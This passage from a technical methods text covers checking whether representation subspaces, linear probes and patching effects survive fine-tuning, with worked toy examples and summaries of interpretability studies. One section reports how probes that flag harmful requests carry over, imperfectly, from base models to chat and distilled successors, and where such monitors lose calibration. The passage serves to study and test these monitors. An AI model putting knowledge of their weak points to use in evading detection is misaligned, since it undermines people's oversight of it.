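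A grouped split also changes the effective sample size. Ten thousand tokens from 40 texts are closer to 40 independent observations than to 10,000, so error bars should come from resampling texts rather than tokens.

### What to measure on the held-out set

The first measure is the share of an activation change that lies in the subspace. Take two held-out inputs that differ only in the property under study, and let δ be the difference between their activations in the fine-tuned model. A subspace with orthonormal columns V captures

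‖Vᵀδ‖² / ‖δ‖².

In the toy network after a 30-degree rotation, raising the first base entry by 4 changes the fine-tuned activation by δ = (3.46, 2, 0). The matched subspace, spanned by (0.87, 0.5, 0), captures all of this change, and the frozen base subspace e1 captures 0.75 of its squared length.

Principal components score well on this measure for the inputs used to fit them, even if the data has no structure. Suppose we draw 50 vectors of noise in 4,096 dimensions. Their top ten principal components capture about 23% of their squared length, but only 0.24% of the squared length of new noise vectors.

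Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used held-out data to avoid this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*. They changed only the content of a rule or a piece of evidence in a prompt, then subtracted one version's activation from the other's. They fitted ten principal components to half of these differences and measured the share of the other half that the components captured. This share was well above the 0.2% expected from a random subspace, and higher for rules than for evidence. Cross-fitting, which repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the results, gives every difference a held-out score.

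The 0.2% baseline is k/d, which is lenient, and ten components fitted to unrelated edits of the prompt would be a stricter comparison. The study also covers only changes within one model. To apply the measure to fine-tuning, we would fit the matched subspace on half of the input pairs and measure how much of the fine-tuned model's δ it captures on the other half.

The second measure is the prediction error of the frozen alignment map. If the map predicts fine-tuned activations Ŷ from held-out base activations, the share of variance explained is

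1 − ‖Y − Ŷ‖²_F / ‖Y − ȳ‖²_F,

where ȳ is the average fine-tuned activation on the fitting inputs. A value of 0 means that the map does no better than always predicting that average.

The toy network's four inputs don't determine the sign of e3 in the Procrustes map, but held-out activations can show whether the sign is correct. Suppose these activations vary by ±3 along e3 and by ±2 and ±5 along the other axes. A map with the correct sign explains all the variance. With the wrong sign, the squared error is 36 per input out of a total of 38, so the map explains only 5%.

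A few large components can dominate this measure, as they do in fitting. We should also compute it within the matched subspace by comparing the predicted and actual values of Vᵀy for each fine-tuned activation y.

The third measure is the rank of the chosen partner. We recompute the similarity between a base subspace and every candidate on the held-out set, then find the rank of the partner chosen on the training data. With 200 candidates, an unrelated partner would rank first 0.5% of the time. Two nearly identical candidates may swap ranks for no important reason, so we report the similarity as well as the rank.

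Comparing a match with the other candidates is useful because they may also score well on held-out data. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single coordinates between separately trained language models. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other on training sentences, then measured the correlation of that pair on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27, and it was still 0.25 when they first applied a random rotation to one model, which mixes all its coordinates. The score of 0.27 alone therefore doesn't show that the models share individual coordinates.

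Most of the correlation therefore came from broad patterns that many directions share. The remaining difference of 0.02 was positive in all 12 pairs of models, and de Varda and colleagues take it as evidence that the axes are partly, though far from fully, shared across models. Held-out scoring removed the effect of luck in choosing partners, but the random rotation was needed to show how little of the score was specific to the original axes.

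They also excluded the first token of each sentence, and some final tokens, because the activations at these positions had norms orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the scores. Testing on held-out data does not correct this, because such outliers occur on both sides of any split.

### The floor and the ceiling

To find out what the procedure would score if the checkpoints had nothing in common, we shuffle the pairing of inputs. Each base activation is then next to a fine-tuned activation from some other input. The subspaces themselves can stay as they are if we fitted them to each checkpoint separately, but we rerun everything that used the pairing, including the alignment map, the similarity table, the assignment and the choice of layer. After K shuffles, the p-value is

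p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

With 199 shuffles, the lowest possible value is 0.005.

Correcting each layer's score separately and then taking the best layer isn't enough. When Gröger and colleagues tested this on random data, the maximum still rose with the number of layers. They instead apply the same shuffle to all layers of a model, which preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, and recompute the maximum after each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows the same procedure.

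The correction can change a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models to check an earlier claim that more capable models have more similar representations. Correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, partly because CKA between unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. For a measure that compares only each input's nearest neighbours in the two models, the correlation stayed at about 0.85.

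However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that correcting a maximum can reverse the order of two scores, because the layer pair with the highest chance score largely sets the threshold for all pairs. Similarly, if we search over subspaces of different sizes, the largest have the highest chance scores, so a real match between two small subspaces might not pass the common threshold. We can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each size and then correcting for the number of sizes.

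If the inputs come in families of related prompts, we also have to shuffle whole families, because splitting them up would destroy similarities that have nothing to do with the match and make the null scores too low.

Even a correct shuffle test is easy to pass for a fine-tuned model, because the model's activations on an input almost always resemble the base model's activations on that input more than those on another. A low p-value therefore shows only that some relationship remains, which we already expected. A more informative test shuffles only among similar inputs, such as tokens at the same position in the same template, or compares the chosen partner subspace with random subspaces of the same size and variance.

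The ceiling is the score for matching two separate fits of the base model's subspace, using the same procedure and held-out inputs as the match between checkpoints. If the two fits use separate halves of the fitting inputs, the ceiling also reflects the effect of limited data. For a fair comparison, the match between checkpoints should then pair a base subspace fitted on one half with a fine-tuned subspace fitted on the other.

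Suppose the shuffled score (the floor) is 0.20, the match between two base refits (the ceiling) scores 0.80, and the match between checkpoints scores 0.74. The checkpoint match is then (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 90%, of the way from floor to ceiling.

### Maps that carry over to unseen concepts

A strict test of an alignment map is to fit it on some concepts and use it on others. *Emergent Structured Representations* runs this test, though between two prompts for the same model. The model had to name a concept from its description after seeing several worked examples in the prompt. Changing the examples produces a somewhat different subspace at the same layer. The researchers fitted an orthogonal map between the two subspaces on training concepts. They then took two held-out concepts, such as "moon" and "crepe", and subtracted the activation for "crepe" from that for "moon" under the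 first prompt. They mapped this difference into the second prompt's subspace and added it to the activation for "crepe" to see whether the model would favour "moon".

In Llama-3.1 70B, the intervention raised the log-probability of the new word relative to the old one by up to 17.1. This was close to the effect of patching with the second prompt's own subspace and far above that of random subspaces. In Qwen2.5-3B, random subspaces often did as well as the fitted one or better, so the size of the effect alone would have been misleading.

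Murphy and Brostow (2026) ran a similar test on separately trained models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them. Steering the second model with a vector rotated from the first changed the probabilities of other words in much the same pattern as steering it with its own vector, with a rank correlation of 0.78 at mid-depth. A ridge regression scored 0.85, and a rotation fitted to shuffled word pairs scored zero or less.

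The results for image classifiers show why a test needs an upper reference point as well as a null baseline. Rotated vectors from language models raised the score of the target class by 3.10, compared with 0.06 for shuffled rotations. That is far above the baseline, but the classifiers' own vectors raised the score by 13.5, so the rotated vectors had less than a quarter of their effect.

### Probes moved from base models to their successors

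Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works after developers train the model further. The study combined a grouped split, a direct measure of rotation and a test on held-out data. It covered four base models, each with two successors. One was a chat model from the same developer, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger model R1 by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with R1.

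The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. One prompt might ask how to kill a Python process, and its counterpart how to kill a person. Tsatsos grouped each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart, which gave eight groups, and held out each group once. To choose the layer without using the held-out group, Tsatsos trained a simple reader at every layer on six of the other seven groups and scored it on the seventh, repeating this until each of the seven had been scored.

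The probe was a logistic regression on residual-stream activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos trained it on the base model and applied it unchanged to the successors, keeping the base model's scaling of each coordinate. This amounts to using the identity as the alignment map. The score was the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. Tsatsos also computed safety directions for the base model and each successor by difference of means, and measured the angle between them.

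| Base model (its AUC) | Successor | Rotation | AUC of base probe | Change | AUC of successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | −0.003 | 0.881 |
| | Chat | 33.6° | 0.872 | −0.006 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | −0.011 | 0.930 |
| | Chat | 24.2° | 0.925 | +0.017 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | +0.003 | 0.923 |
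| | Chat | 17.4° | 0.926 | +0.027 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | +0.010 | 0.958 |
| | Chat | 17.1° | 0.938 | +0.006 | 0.948 |

The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The 95% intervals for the distilled models all include zero, but one extends down to −0.045, so a modest loss is still possible. The intervals are also too narrow, because any two of the eight folds share six of their seven training groups and their results therefore aren't independent. We can't tell from one dataset how much wider the intervals should be. Tsatsos relies instead on agreement between the four families, which is reassuring, although three of the families come from Qwen2.5 and all the distilled models come from the same recipe.

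Testing on a second dataset avoids the problem with the folds. Tsatsos trained each probe on all of XSTest and tested it on 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench. The AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 between base model and successor, so the transfer also worked on prompts from another source.

The probes themselves did worse on XSTest and OR-Bench. On XSTest, the base models' probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier that saw only the prompt's text. On OR-Bench, the probes had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 29 to 42% of the benign requests that sound harmful, so part of what transferred is sensitivity to how harmful a prompt sounds. The default threshold also transferred less well than the ranking, since the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of these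 benign requests in the distilled models. AUC does not reflect this kind of change because it stays the same when all scores rise equally.

To see whether a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees is unusual, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from the ways of dividing the eight groups into two sets of four. The other three were based on whether the prompt was long, began with "How" or contained a capitalised word after the first. In the distilled models, most of these directions rotated about as far as the safety direction, and the one for length rotated further. Distillation seems to have rotated directions in general, with no special effect on the safety direction.

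Noise probably doesn't explain the rotation, because correcting for it with random half-splits of the prompts changed the cosines by at most 0.03. The weights of a base model's probe and a distilled model's own probe had cosines of 0.67 to 0.77, but the study didn't measure how much two probes for the same model would differ, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to distillation.

### Why the angle did not predict transfer

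A probe measures only the component of an activation along its weight vector. Suppose unsafe and safe prompts in the toy network differ by (4, 0, 0), and the probe has weight vector e1. If fine-tuning changes the difference to (4, 0, 2.8), the safety direction has rotated by 35 degrees, but the probe still measures a difference of 4 because the separation along e1 hasn't changed. If the difference had rotated by the same angle without growing, it would be (3.28, 0, 2.29), and the probe would measure 18% less separation.

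In the second case, if the two classes are round Gaussian clouds that rotate without changing shape, a transferred probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, which would be 82 to 86% for the distilled models. The transferred probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that the successor's own probe achieved, which suggests that part of the rotation was of the first kind. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because it rests on four averages.

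Even the lost separation has little effect on AUC. For Gaussian clouds whose means are d′ standard deviations apart,

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Starting from an AUC of 0.90, a 17-degree rotation would lower it to 0.89 and a 35-degree rotation to 0.85. The successors also separated the two classes better than their base models did, in all eight cases, which could offset a loss of this size.

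The expected difference between the smallest and largest rotation is thus about 0.04, no larger than the study's widest error bar. With eight successors, the study was very unlikely to detect a relationship between angle and transfer even if there was one. The result shows that rotations of up to 35 degrees can be harmless to a probe. By the same formula, an 80-degree rotation would reduce the AUC from 0.90 to 0.59, so larger angles should still be a warning.

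Tsatsos ran no causal test and did not measure the models' behaviour. The probes show that the successors still carry the information in a form that the base model's reader can use, but a probe would score just as well if a successor had stopped using that information. Konrad and colleagues' results on moral framing illustrate this.

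## Testing whether the base subspace keeps its causal effect

We test whether the fine-tuned model still uses the information in the base subspace by changing the content of that subspace in the fine-tuned model and checking whether the output changes as it did in the base model.

### The test step by step

The test needs held-out pairs of inputs that differ in the property under study and call for different answers. Both checkpoints get the same pairs in the same prompt format, because switching one to a chat format would mix the effect of training with that of the prompt. Laubrock (2026) takes this precaution in *Represented but misread*, which compares six base models with the assistants that developers made from them by further training.

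The output measure is the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the receiving input's answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this logit difference, partly because it can also reveal components that push against the correct answer. The effect of an intervention is the average amount by which it raises the logit difference. The steps are:

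1. In the base model, patch the base subspace U to get its effect, E_base(U), and patch the whole state at the same layer and token to get G_base.
2. Check that E_base(U) is clearly larger than the effect of random subspaces of the same size. If it isn't, there is no effect whose survival we could test.
3. In the fine-tuned model, patch the frozen base subspace on the same pairs to get E_ft(U). The receiving and source activations both come from the fine-tuned model, and only U comes from the base model.
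4. Repeat step 3 with the mapped subspace, the matched subspace, random subspaces and the whole state, which gives G_ft.

We have to choose the pairs without looking at their effects. If we kept only the pairs on which the base subspace worked well, we would inflate E_base(U), and the effect would seem to have shrunk in the fine-tuned model.

In the toy network after the 30-degree rotation, the two inputs differ by (3.46, 2, 0) and the readout is (0.87, 0.5, 0). Patching e1 transfers only the first component, 3.46, which the readout multiplies by 0.87, so the output changes by 3.

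| Patched in the fine-tuned toy network | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Frozen base subspace (e1) | 3 |
| Mapped base subspace | 4 |
| Matched subspace | 4 |
| Everything except e1 | 1 |
| Random direction, on average | 1.33 |
| Whole state | 4 |

The frozen subspace loses effect both because it misses part of the change in the input and because the readout has rotated partly away from it. Its effect scales with cos²θ, whereas a probe's reading scales with cos θ. In this network, a 35-degree rotation, the largest that Tsatsos measured for a safety direction, would reduce a probe's reading by 18% and an interchange's effect by 33%. A probe that transfers well therefore doesn't guarantee that an intervention will transfer equally well.

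Comparing the versions narrows down what happened:

- If the frozen subspace fails and the mapped one works, the subspace moved together with the coordinates around it.
- If only the matched subspace works, the effect moved in a way that the map didn't capture.
- If whole-state patching works but no single subspace does, the effect may have spread over several subspaces.
- If even whole-state patching does nothing, the model no longer passes the property through this layer and token.

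Intervening on a learned subspace can also change the output more than intervening on the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such an effect inflated. It is a reason to distrust the subspace, not evidence that more of its causal effect survived fine-tuning.

### Absolute retention and share retention

Two scores summarise how much of the effect the frozen subspace has kept. Absolute retention compares the effects directly:

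E_ft(U) / E_base(U).

Share retention compares the effect shares, which are the subspace's effects as fractions of the whole-state effects:

[E_ft(U) / G_ft] / [E_base(U) / G_base].

Share retention therefore equals absolute retention divided by G_ft/G_base, the factor by which the whole-state effect changed. The two scores agree when this effect stays the same but can differ widely when it changes.

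| What fine-tuning did | Subspace effect | Whole-state effect | Absolute retention | Share retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated activations and readout by 30 degrees | 4 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Added a second route outside the subspace | 4 → 4 | 4 → 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Halved all logits | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the toy network, the second route could mean that the inputs now differ by (4, 4, 0) and the readout adds the first two entries. Patching e1 still moves the output by 4, but patching the whole state now moves it by 8. A reader given only absolute retention would miss that half of the effect now comes from elsewhere, and one given only share retention might conclude that the old route had lost half its strength.

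The third row matters because fine-tuning often rescales a model's outputs. In Laubrock's six models, the standard deviation of the answer's log-odds across texts of the same class was 0.21 to 0.53 nats before post-training and 0.61 to 2.89 nats after it. An absolute retention of 2 could therefore be due entirely to this overall rescaling.

Some studies divide by a different quantity. *Test, then Route* (2026), which traces how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, measures recovery as

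R = (LD_patched − LD_receiving) / (LD_source − LD_receiving),

where LD is the logit difference between the two answers, and the source and receiving runs are unpatched. This compares the patch with swapping the entire input. If half of the information reaches the output through other tokens, even whole-state patching gives an R of only 0.5. A low R for a subspace therefore doesn't tell us whether we chose the wrong subspace or the wrong place. The effect share does, because its denominator is the whole-state effect at the same place.

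### Small denominators and uncertainty

Ratios become unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. In Konrad and colleagues' moral-framing study, the pretrained model's effect was indistinguishable from zero, so a retention score based on it would be meaningless. Less extreme cases are easier to miss. Suppose both models have an estimated effect of 0.2, but the uncertainty interval for the base model's effect is 0.05 to 0.35. The estimated absolute retention is 1, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 4, even if we knew the fine-tuned effect exactly.

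Averaging the effects before dividing keeps pairs with very small whole-state effects from dominating the result. Suppose three pairs have whole-state effects of 4, 4 and 0.1 and subspace effects of 3, 3 and 0.3. The average of the three ratios is 1.5, which would suggest that the subspace has a larger effect than the whole state. The ratio of the average subspace effect to the average whole-state effect is 0.78.

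We should also set a minimum effect in advance and report no ratio whose denominator falls below it. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* does this for the features it ablates, but its minimum is low (a hundred-millionth of the output's squared size) and serves mainly to keep the denominator positive. For retention, it makes sense to use a stricter rule that requires the interval for each denominator to exclude zero. If an interval includes zero, we can still report the difference E_ft(U) − E_base(U), which needs no division.

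Paired resampling gives an interval for the ratio itself. We sample the held-out pairs with replacement, compute all four effects on the same draw, and calculate both retention scores. After a few thousand draws, the interval for each score is the middle 95% of its values. We use the same draw for both checkpoints because some pairs produce large effects in both models, and that variation largely cancels in the ratio only if the checkpoints share their pairs.

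Related pairs stay together in each draw, as in Laubrock's study, which resampled each human-written text together with all the AI-written texts derived from it. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of inputs, so the whole test is worth repeating with several fits of the base subspace.

A logit difference can also have the right sign when the patch has broken the model, with both answers very unlikely and the model about to produce nonsense. *Test, then Route* counts a change of answer only if the two answers together keep at least 30% of the probability, and Laubrock excludes conditions below the same limit from the main comparisons. For a survival test, we would report how often each intervention falls below this limit in each checkpoint, since a frozen subspace may disrupt the fine-tuned model more than the base model.

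### What random subspaces can do

If the readout is linear, a random k-dimensional subspace produces on average k/d of the whole-state effect, for the same reason that two random subspaces overlap by k/d. In the toy network, this is a third of the whole-state effect of 4. In a model with thousands of dimensions, it is close to zero, so we might expect any real effect to easily exceed it.

Measured floors can be much higher. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tests language models on short texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a painting. It uses DAS to find a subspace that controls which colour the model names. In Qwen2.5-3B, patching a single learned direction made the model name the painting's colour on 96% of 200 held-out items, averaged over three seeds. A random direction did so on 56%, and a difference-of-means direction on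 59%, which might have looked like a modest effect without the random baseline.

Steele and colleagues attribute the floor to colour information that leaks through any patched direction. Leakage probably doesn't explain all of it, because one random direction should carry only about a two-thousandth of the change. Random eight-dimensional subspaces also scored lower (28 to 38%) in their tests on other kinds of context, although they transferred more of the change. The floor may include items on which the model would have named that colour anyway, and measuring the rate without a patch would show how many. The change in logit difference doesn't have this problem because it is zero without a patch.

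A high floor distorts retention. Suppose DAS scores 0.96 in the base model, the floor is 0.56 in both checkpoints, and the frozen subspace scores 0.56 in the fine-tuned model. The subspace then does no better than a random direction, yet the raw ratio of the fine-tuned score to the base score is still 0.58. Subtracting the floor from both scores before dividing gives a retention of 0.

Steele and colleagues make a similar correction in an experiment that resembles a frozen-subspace test, with kinds of context in place of checkpoints. They trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs or the past. Their transfer index is

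(observed rate − random floor) / (rate on the original kind − random floor).

An index of at least 0.7 was chosen in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. The averages for three model families were 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. In the families averaging 0.73 and 0.71, the range over three seeds extended below 0.7, so whether they count as sharing a mechanism depends on the exact threshold.

The floor also needs many random draws. When Steele and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector, three random directions at the same layer changed the answer on 2% to 57% of items. Their hand-built direction changed 48%, so whether it beat a random direction depended on which one was drawn. It lay within the range of 20 random directions.

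Random directions can also be too weak a control. Activations may barely vary along them, in which case patching replaces a number with nearly the same number. In steering experiments, Laubrock used 100 control directions along which the activations do vary. Laubrock drew 50 of them from the 20 largest principal components of the activations, and made the other 50 by splitting the texts of each class into random halves and subtracting one half's mean from the other's.

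A different control patches everything except the subspace. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) compares replacing UUᵀh with replacing the remainder, (I − UUᵀ)h, using the same source input. Patching the subspace had the larger effect in all 21 combinations of language model and test group, and in all nine tests on an image model. This comparison is demanding for a small subspace because the remainder has far more dimensions. In the toy network, patching the frozen subspace has three times the effect of patching the remainder after a 30-degree rotation, the same effect at 45 degrees and one third of the effect at 60.

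### Matched subspaces with different effects

The test also shows whether the matching step found a subspace that does the same job. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* measured how often a geometric match fails in this respect. The study used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained SAEs from five random seeds in each of three settings. It matched the features of different SAEs by the cosine between their directions, using the Hungarian method. It then removed a feature and, separately, its match, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output on held-out images. If these changes are δ and δ′, the error is

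Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half as long as the original change.

In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. Even close geometric matches often failed. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both their output directions and the directions they respond to, but 208 of them failed. No pair passed with shuffled matches or with SAEs that had random output directions, so the threshold of 0.25 wasn't too easy.

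Direction is only part of what a feature adds to an activation. At the layer where the study removed the features, the same error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the output directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activity across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activity. Suppose the directions and overall activity are identical, so c = r = 1. The pair still fails if ρ is below 0.875, because the features are active on partly different tokens. A rule based on this formula predicted the outcome correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It wasn't infallible, however. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, and it failed again on new images, so later layers can turn a small difference into a large one.

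The study compared SAEs for one unchanged encoder, so the failures it found come from refitting and matching. A comparison between checkpoints will therefore include some matched subspaces that have the wrong effect even if fine-tuning changed nothing.

Retention scores can hide similar failures because they compare averages. Suppose patching U moves the base model's output by 4, 4, 0 and 0 on four pairs, and the fine-tuned model's by 0, 0, 4 and 4. Absolute retention is 1, but patching now affects only the two pairs it didn't affect before. The error defined above is 64/32 = 2, far over the threshold. If fine-tuning has rescaled the logits, we can correlate the effects across pairs instead, which gives −1 here.

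### Ablation and interchange

We can also compute retention for ablation by comparing how much it shrinks the difference between the two inputs' outputs in each checkpoint. In the rotated toy network, setting e1 to zero shrinks this difference from 4 to 1, a reduction of 3, which is the same amount that the interchange transferred. The two amounts are always equal when the readout is linear.

Ablation and patching can disagree when the network combines two copies of the information. Suppose the first two entries are both 1 for one input and both 5 for the other, and the output is whichever entry is larger. Ablating e1 leaves the outputs at 1 and 5, so e1 isn't necessary. But patching a 5 into e1 of the first input raises its output to 5, so e1 is enough to produce the whole effect. If the output is instead the smaller entry, ablating e1 sets both outputs to 0, but patching a 5 into e1 of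 the first input changes nothing, so e1 is necessary but not enough to produce the effect.

The direction of the patch also matters. With the larger-entry rule, patching a 1 into e1 of the second input has no effect because the second entry is still 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe mirrored test sets, which include every pair in both directions. On such a set, the effect of e1 would average 2, because it is 4 in one direction and 0 in the other. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal the second copy.

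Fine-tuning could create a second copy of this kind. Interchanging the frozen subspace might then still have its full effect, while ablating it would no longer do any damage. The model could still use the base representation but would no longer depend on it. Running both interventions in both checkpoints distinguishes this case from ordinary survival.

Ablation can also fail because of how we remove the content. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network with known feature directions and more features than dimensions. Each of 22 features had a counterpart in the SAE with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 counterparts never became active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one.

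Some of these failures arose because the network had stored two features in opposite directions along the same line. An SAE feature on that line has a cosine near 1 with one of them and near −1 with the other, but it is active for only one. When the other was present, ablating the SAE feature removed nothing, although adding its direction with the correct sign still steered the output strongly. Removing the projection UUᵀh avoids this problem because it deletes content of either sign. Researchers who build the base subspace from SAE features should therefore ablate the subspace itself rather than only switching off the features.

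### Copying activations between models

The interventions so far compare two inputs in one model. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this from cross-model patching, which compares two models on one input. Applied to a subspace, cross-model patching runs both checkpoints on the same text and gives the fine-tuned model the state

h_ft + UUᵀ(h_base − h_ft).

Copying the subspace's values from one model into the other on the same input measures whether fine-tuning's change to those values affects the output, not whether the subspace keeps its causal effect. If fine-tuning left the subspace and its values unchanged, the copied values equal the ones they replace and the measured effect is zero, even though the subspace may still completely control the output.

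A large effect is also ambiguous. In the rotated toy network, both checkpoints output 1 for the first input, but the base activation is (1, 2, 0) and the fine-tuned one is (−0.13, 2.23, 0). Copying the base value along e1 into the fine-tuned activation produces (1, 2.23, 0) and changes the output from 1 to 1.98. The output changes only because the two checkpoints' coordinates no longer match.

The same problem appears in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes. On the first few tokens of unrelated text, the fine-tuned activations differed from the base model's by a fairly constant vector. To test the vector's effect, the researchers ran both models on the same text and, at every token of a middle layer, replaced the fine-tuned activation's component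 along the vector's direction with the base model's. They then measured the change in next-token prediction loss.

They compared this with a stricter control than random vectors, which may lie in directions that later layers ignore. For each of 64 control directions, they took the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. Later layers probably respond to these differences because the model produces both activations itself.

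Restoring the base activations raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the vector helped the models predict those documents. In the Qwen3 and Llama models, restoring them lowered the loss on ordinary text, which supports the researchers' view that the vector is a form of overfitting. The controls had effects near zero.

In Gemma 3 1B, however, the control directions also had noticeable effects. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had changed this model's representations so much that restoring base values along any direction was disruptive. On the fine-tuning documents, the vector's effect was still well above that of the controls. On ordinary text, the loss rose slightly, but by about as much as it did for the controls, so the rise is little evidence that the vector was useful there too.

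High control effects may also make the frozen-subspace test less reliable, because they suggest that the checkpoints' coordinates have drifted apart. A frozen subspace may then fail the test only because it points in the wrong direction, so the mapped subspace becomes the more important comparison.

Copying whole states can also create behaviour that neither model has. Laubrock had models judge whether a human or an AI wrote German textbook summaries, and measured how well they told the two apart with d′, which is 0 at chance and negative if the judgments are reversed. For the Apertus model, d′ was 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 after. Copying the base model's layer-16 states for the tokens after the text into the fine-tuned model raised its d′ to 0.41. Copying in the other direction lowered the base model's d′ to −0.42, a drop nearly twice the difference between the two models.

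A related control suggests that combining the models doesn't disturb every judgment. When Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other, judgments about simple facts, which fine-tuning had barely changed, stayed close to those of the original models. But the models judged facts well and were near chance at judging authorship, and small disturbances can easily reorder the texts when judgments are near chance. Laubrock notes that a fairer control would have been another near-chance judgment that fine-tuning did not change.

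Copying states between the base and fine-tuned models in both directions at least separates what a change in the states can produce from what the fine-tuned model depends on. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied the key-value cache, which holds the vectors through which each new token reads the earlier ones, for 12 fine-tuned behaviours in three models. The base model generally produced simple behaviours, such as always answering in German, when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the reverse copy mostly removed them from the fine-tuned model. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format generally didn't transfer, and fine-tuned models mostly kept them when only the cache for the prompt came from the base model.

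Step-by-step reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B shows why caches need to be swapped in both directions. The fine-tuned model's cache was enough to make the base model reason step by step, but the fine-tuned model also did so with the base model's cache. Loos and Eberle also checked for broken outputs and found that 17 to 41% of the fine-tuned models' answers became repetitive text when the cache was replaced for the entire text in a task that turns sentences into structured commands. Part of the apparent loss of that skill therefore came from damage to the output.

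## How learned interventions can overstate survival

A retention score is only meaningful if the effects it compares reflect what each network does. They may not when training selects the subspace for its effect on the output, as in DAS. A learned direction can change the output more than whole-state patching does, or change it in cases where whole-state patching has no effect.

### How a part can exceed the whole

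Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a linear function of the activation. Let w be the gradient of the output, and let Δ = h_s − h_r be the difference between the source and receiving activations. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the output by w·v. Patching a unit direction u adds u(u·Δ), so its effect is

e(u) = (w·u)(u·Δ).

Now take orthonormal directions u₁, u₂ and so on that span the whole space. The matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ add up to the identity, so

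Σᵢ e(uᵢ) = wᵀ(Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ)Δ = w·Δ,

which is the effect of whole-state patching. In the same way, the effects of a subspace and of everything outside it add up to w·Δ. A subspace therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when patching the rest would push the output back.

Suppose the toy network's readout is (1, 3, 0) instead of e1. The two inputs still differ by (4, 0, 0), so patching either the whole state or e1 alone moves the output by 4. But patching u = (0.81, 0.58, 0), the direction halfway between Δ and w, moves it by 8.32. This patch adds (2.63, 1.90, 0) to the state, and the readout multiplies the second entry by 3. The two inputs have the same second entry, so switching between them never changes it. Patching everything except u adds (1.37, −1.90, 0) and moves the output by −4.32, so the effects of the two patches sum to 4.

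For a single pair, the halfway direction has the largest possible effect. If θ is the angle between w and Δ, that effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the whole-state effect, or 1.2 times at 45 degrees and 3.4 times at 80. At 0 degrees no direction can exceed the whole state, which is why the toy network showed no excess when its readout was parallel to the input change.

A single direction that has to work for many pairs won't necessarily have more effect than the whole state. On a task with twenty possible names as answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that even the best single direction had less effect in every model.

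### How the training objective selects the excess

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the source's answer. This loss keeps falling as the answer becomes more probable, so it favours directions with larger effects, even when those effects exceed the total effect, which is the change in output from replacing the entire input. The alternative is a squared error, (eᵢ − Tᵢ)², which is smallest when the direction's effect on pair i, eᵢ, equals the total effect, Tᵢ.

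Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions with both losses from the same random starting points. They used 14 base models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts and names. They first intervened on the final state, from which the model computes the next token. Patching this whole state has exactly the total effect T, because the input affects the output only through it.

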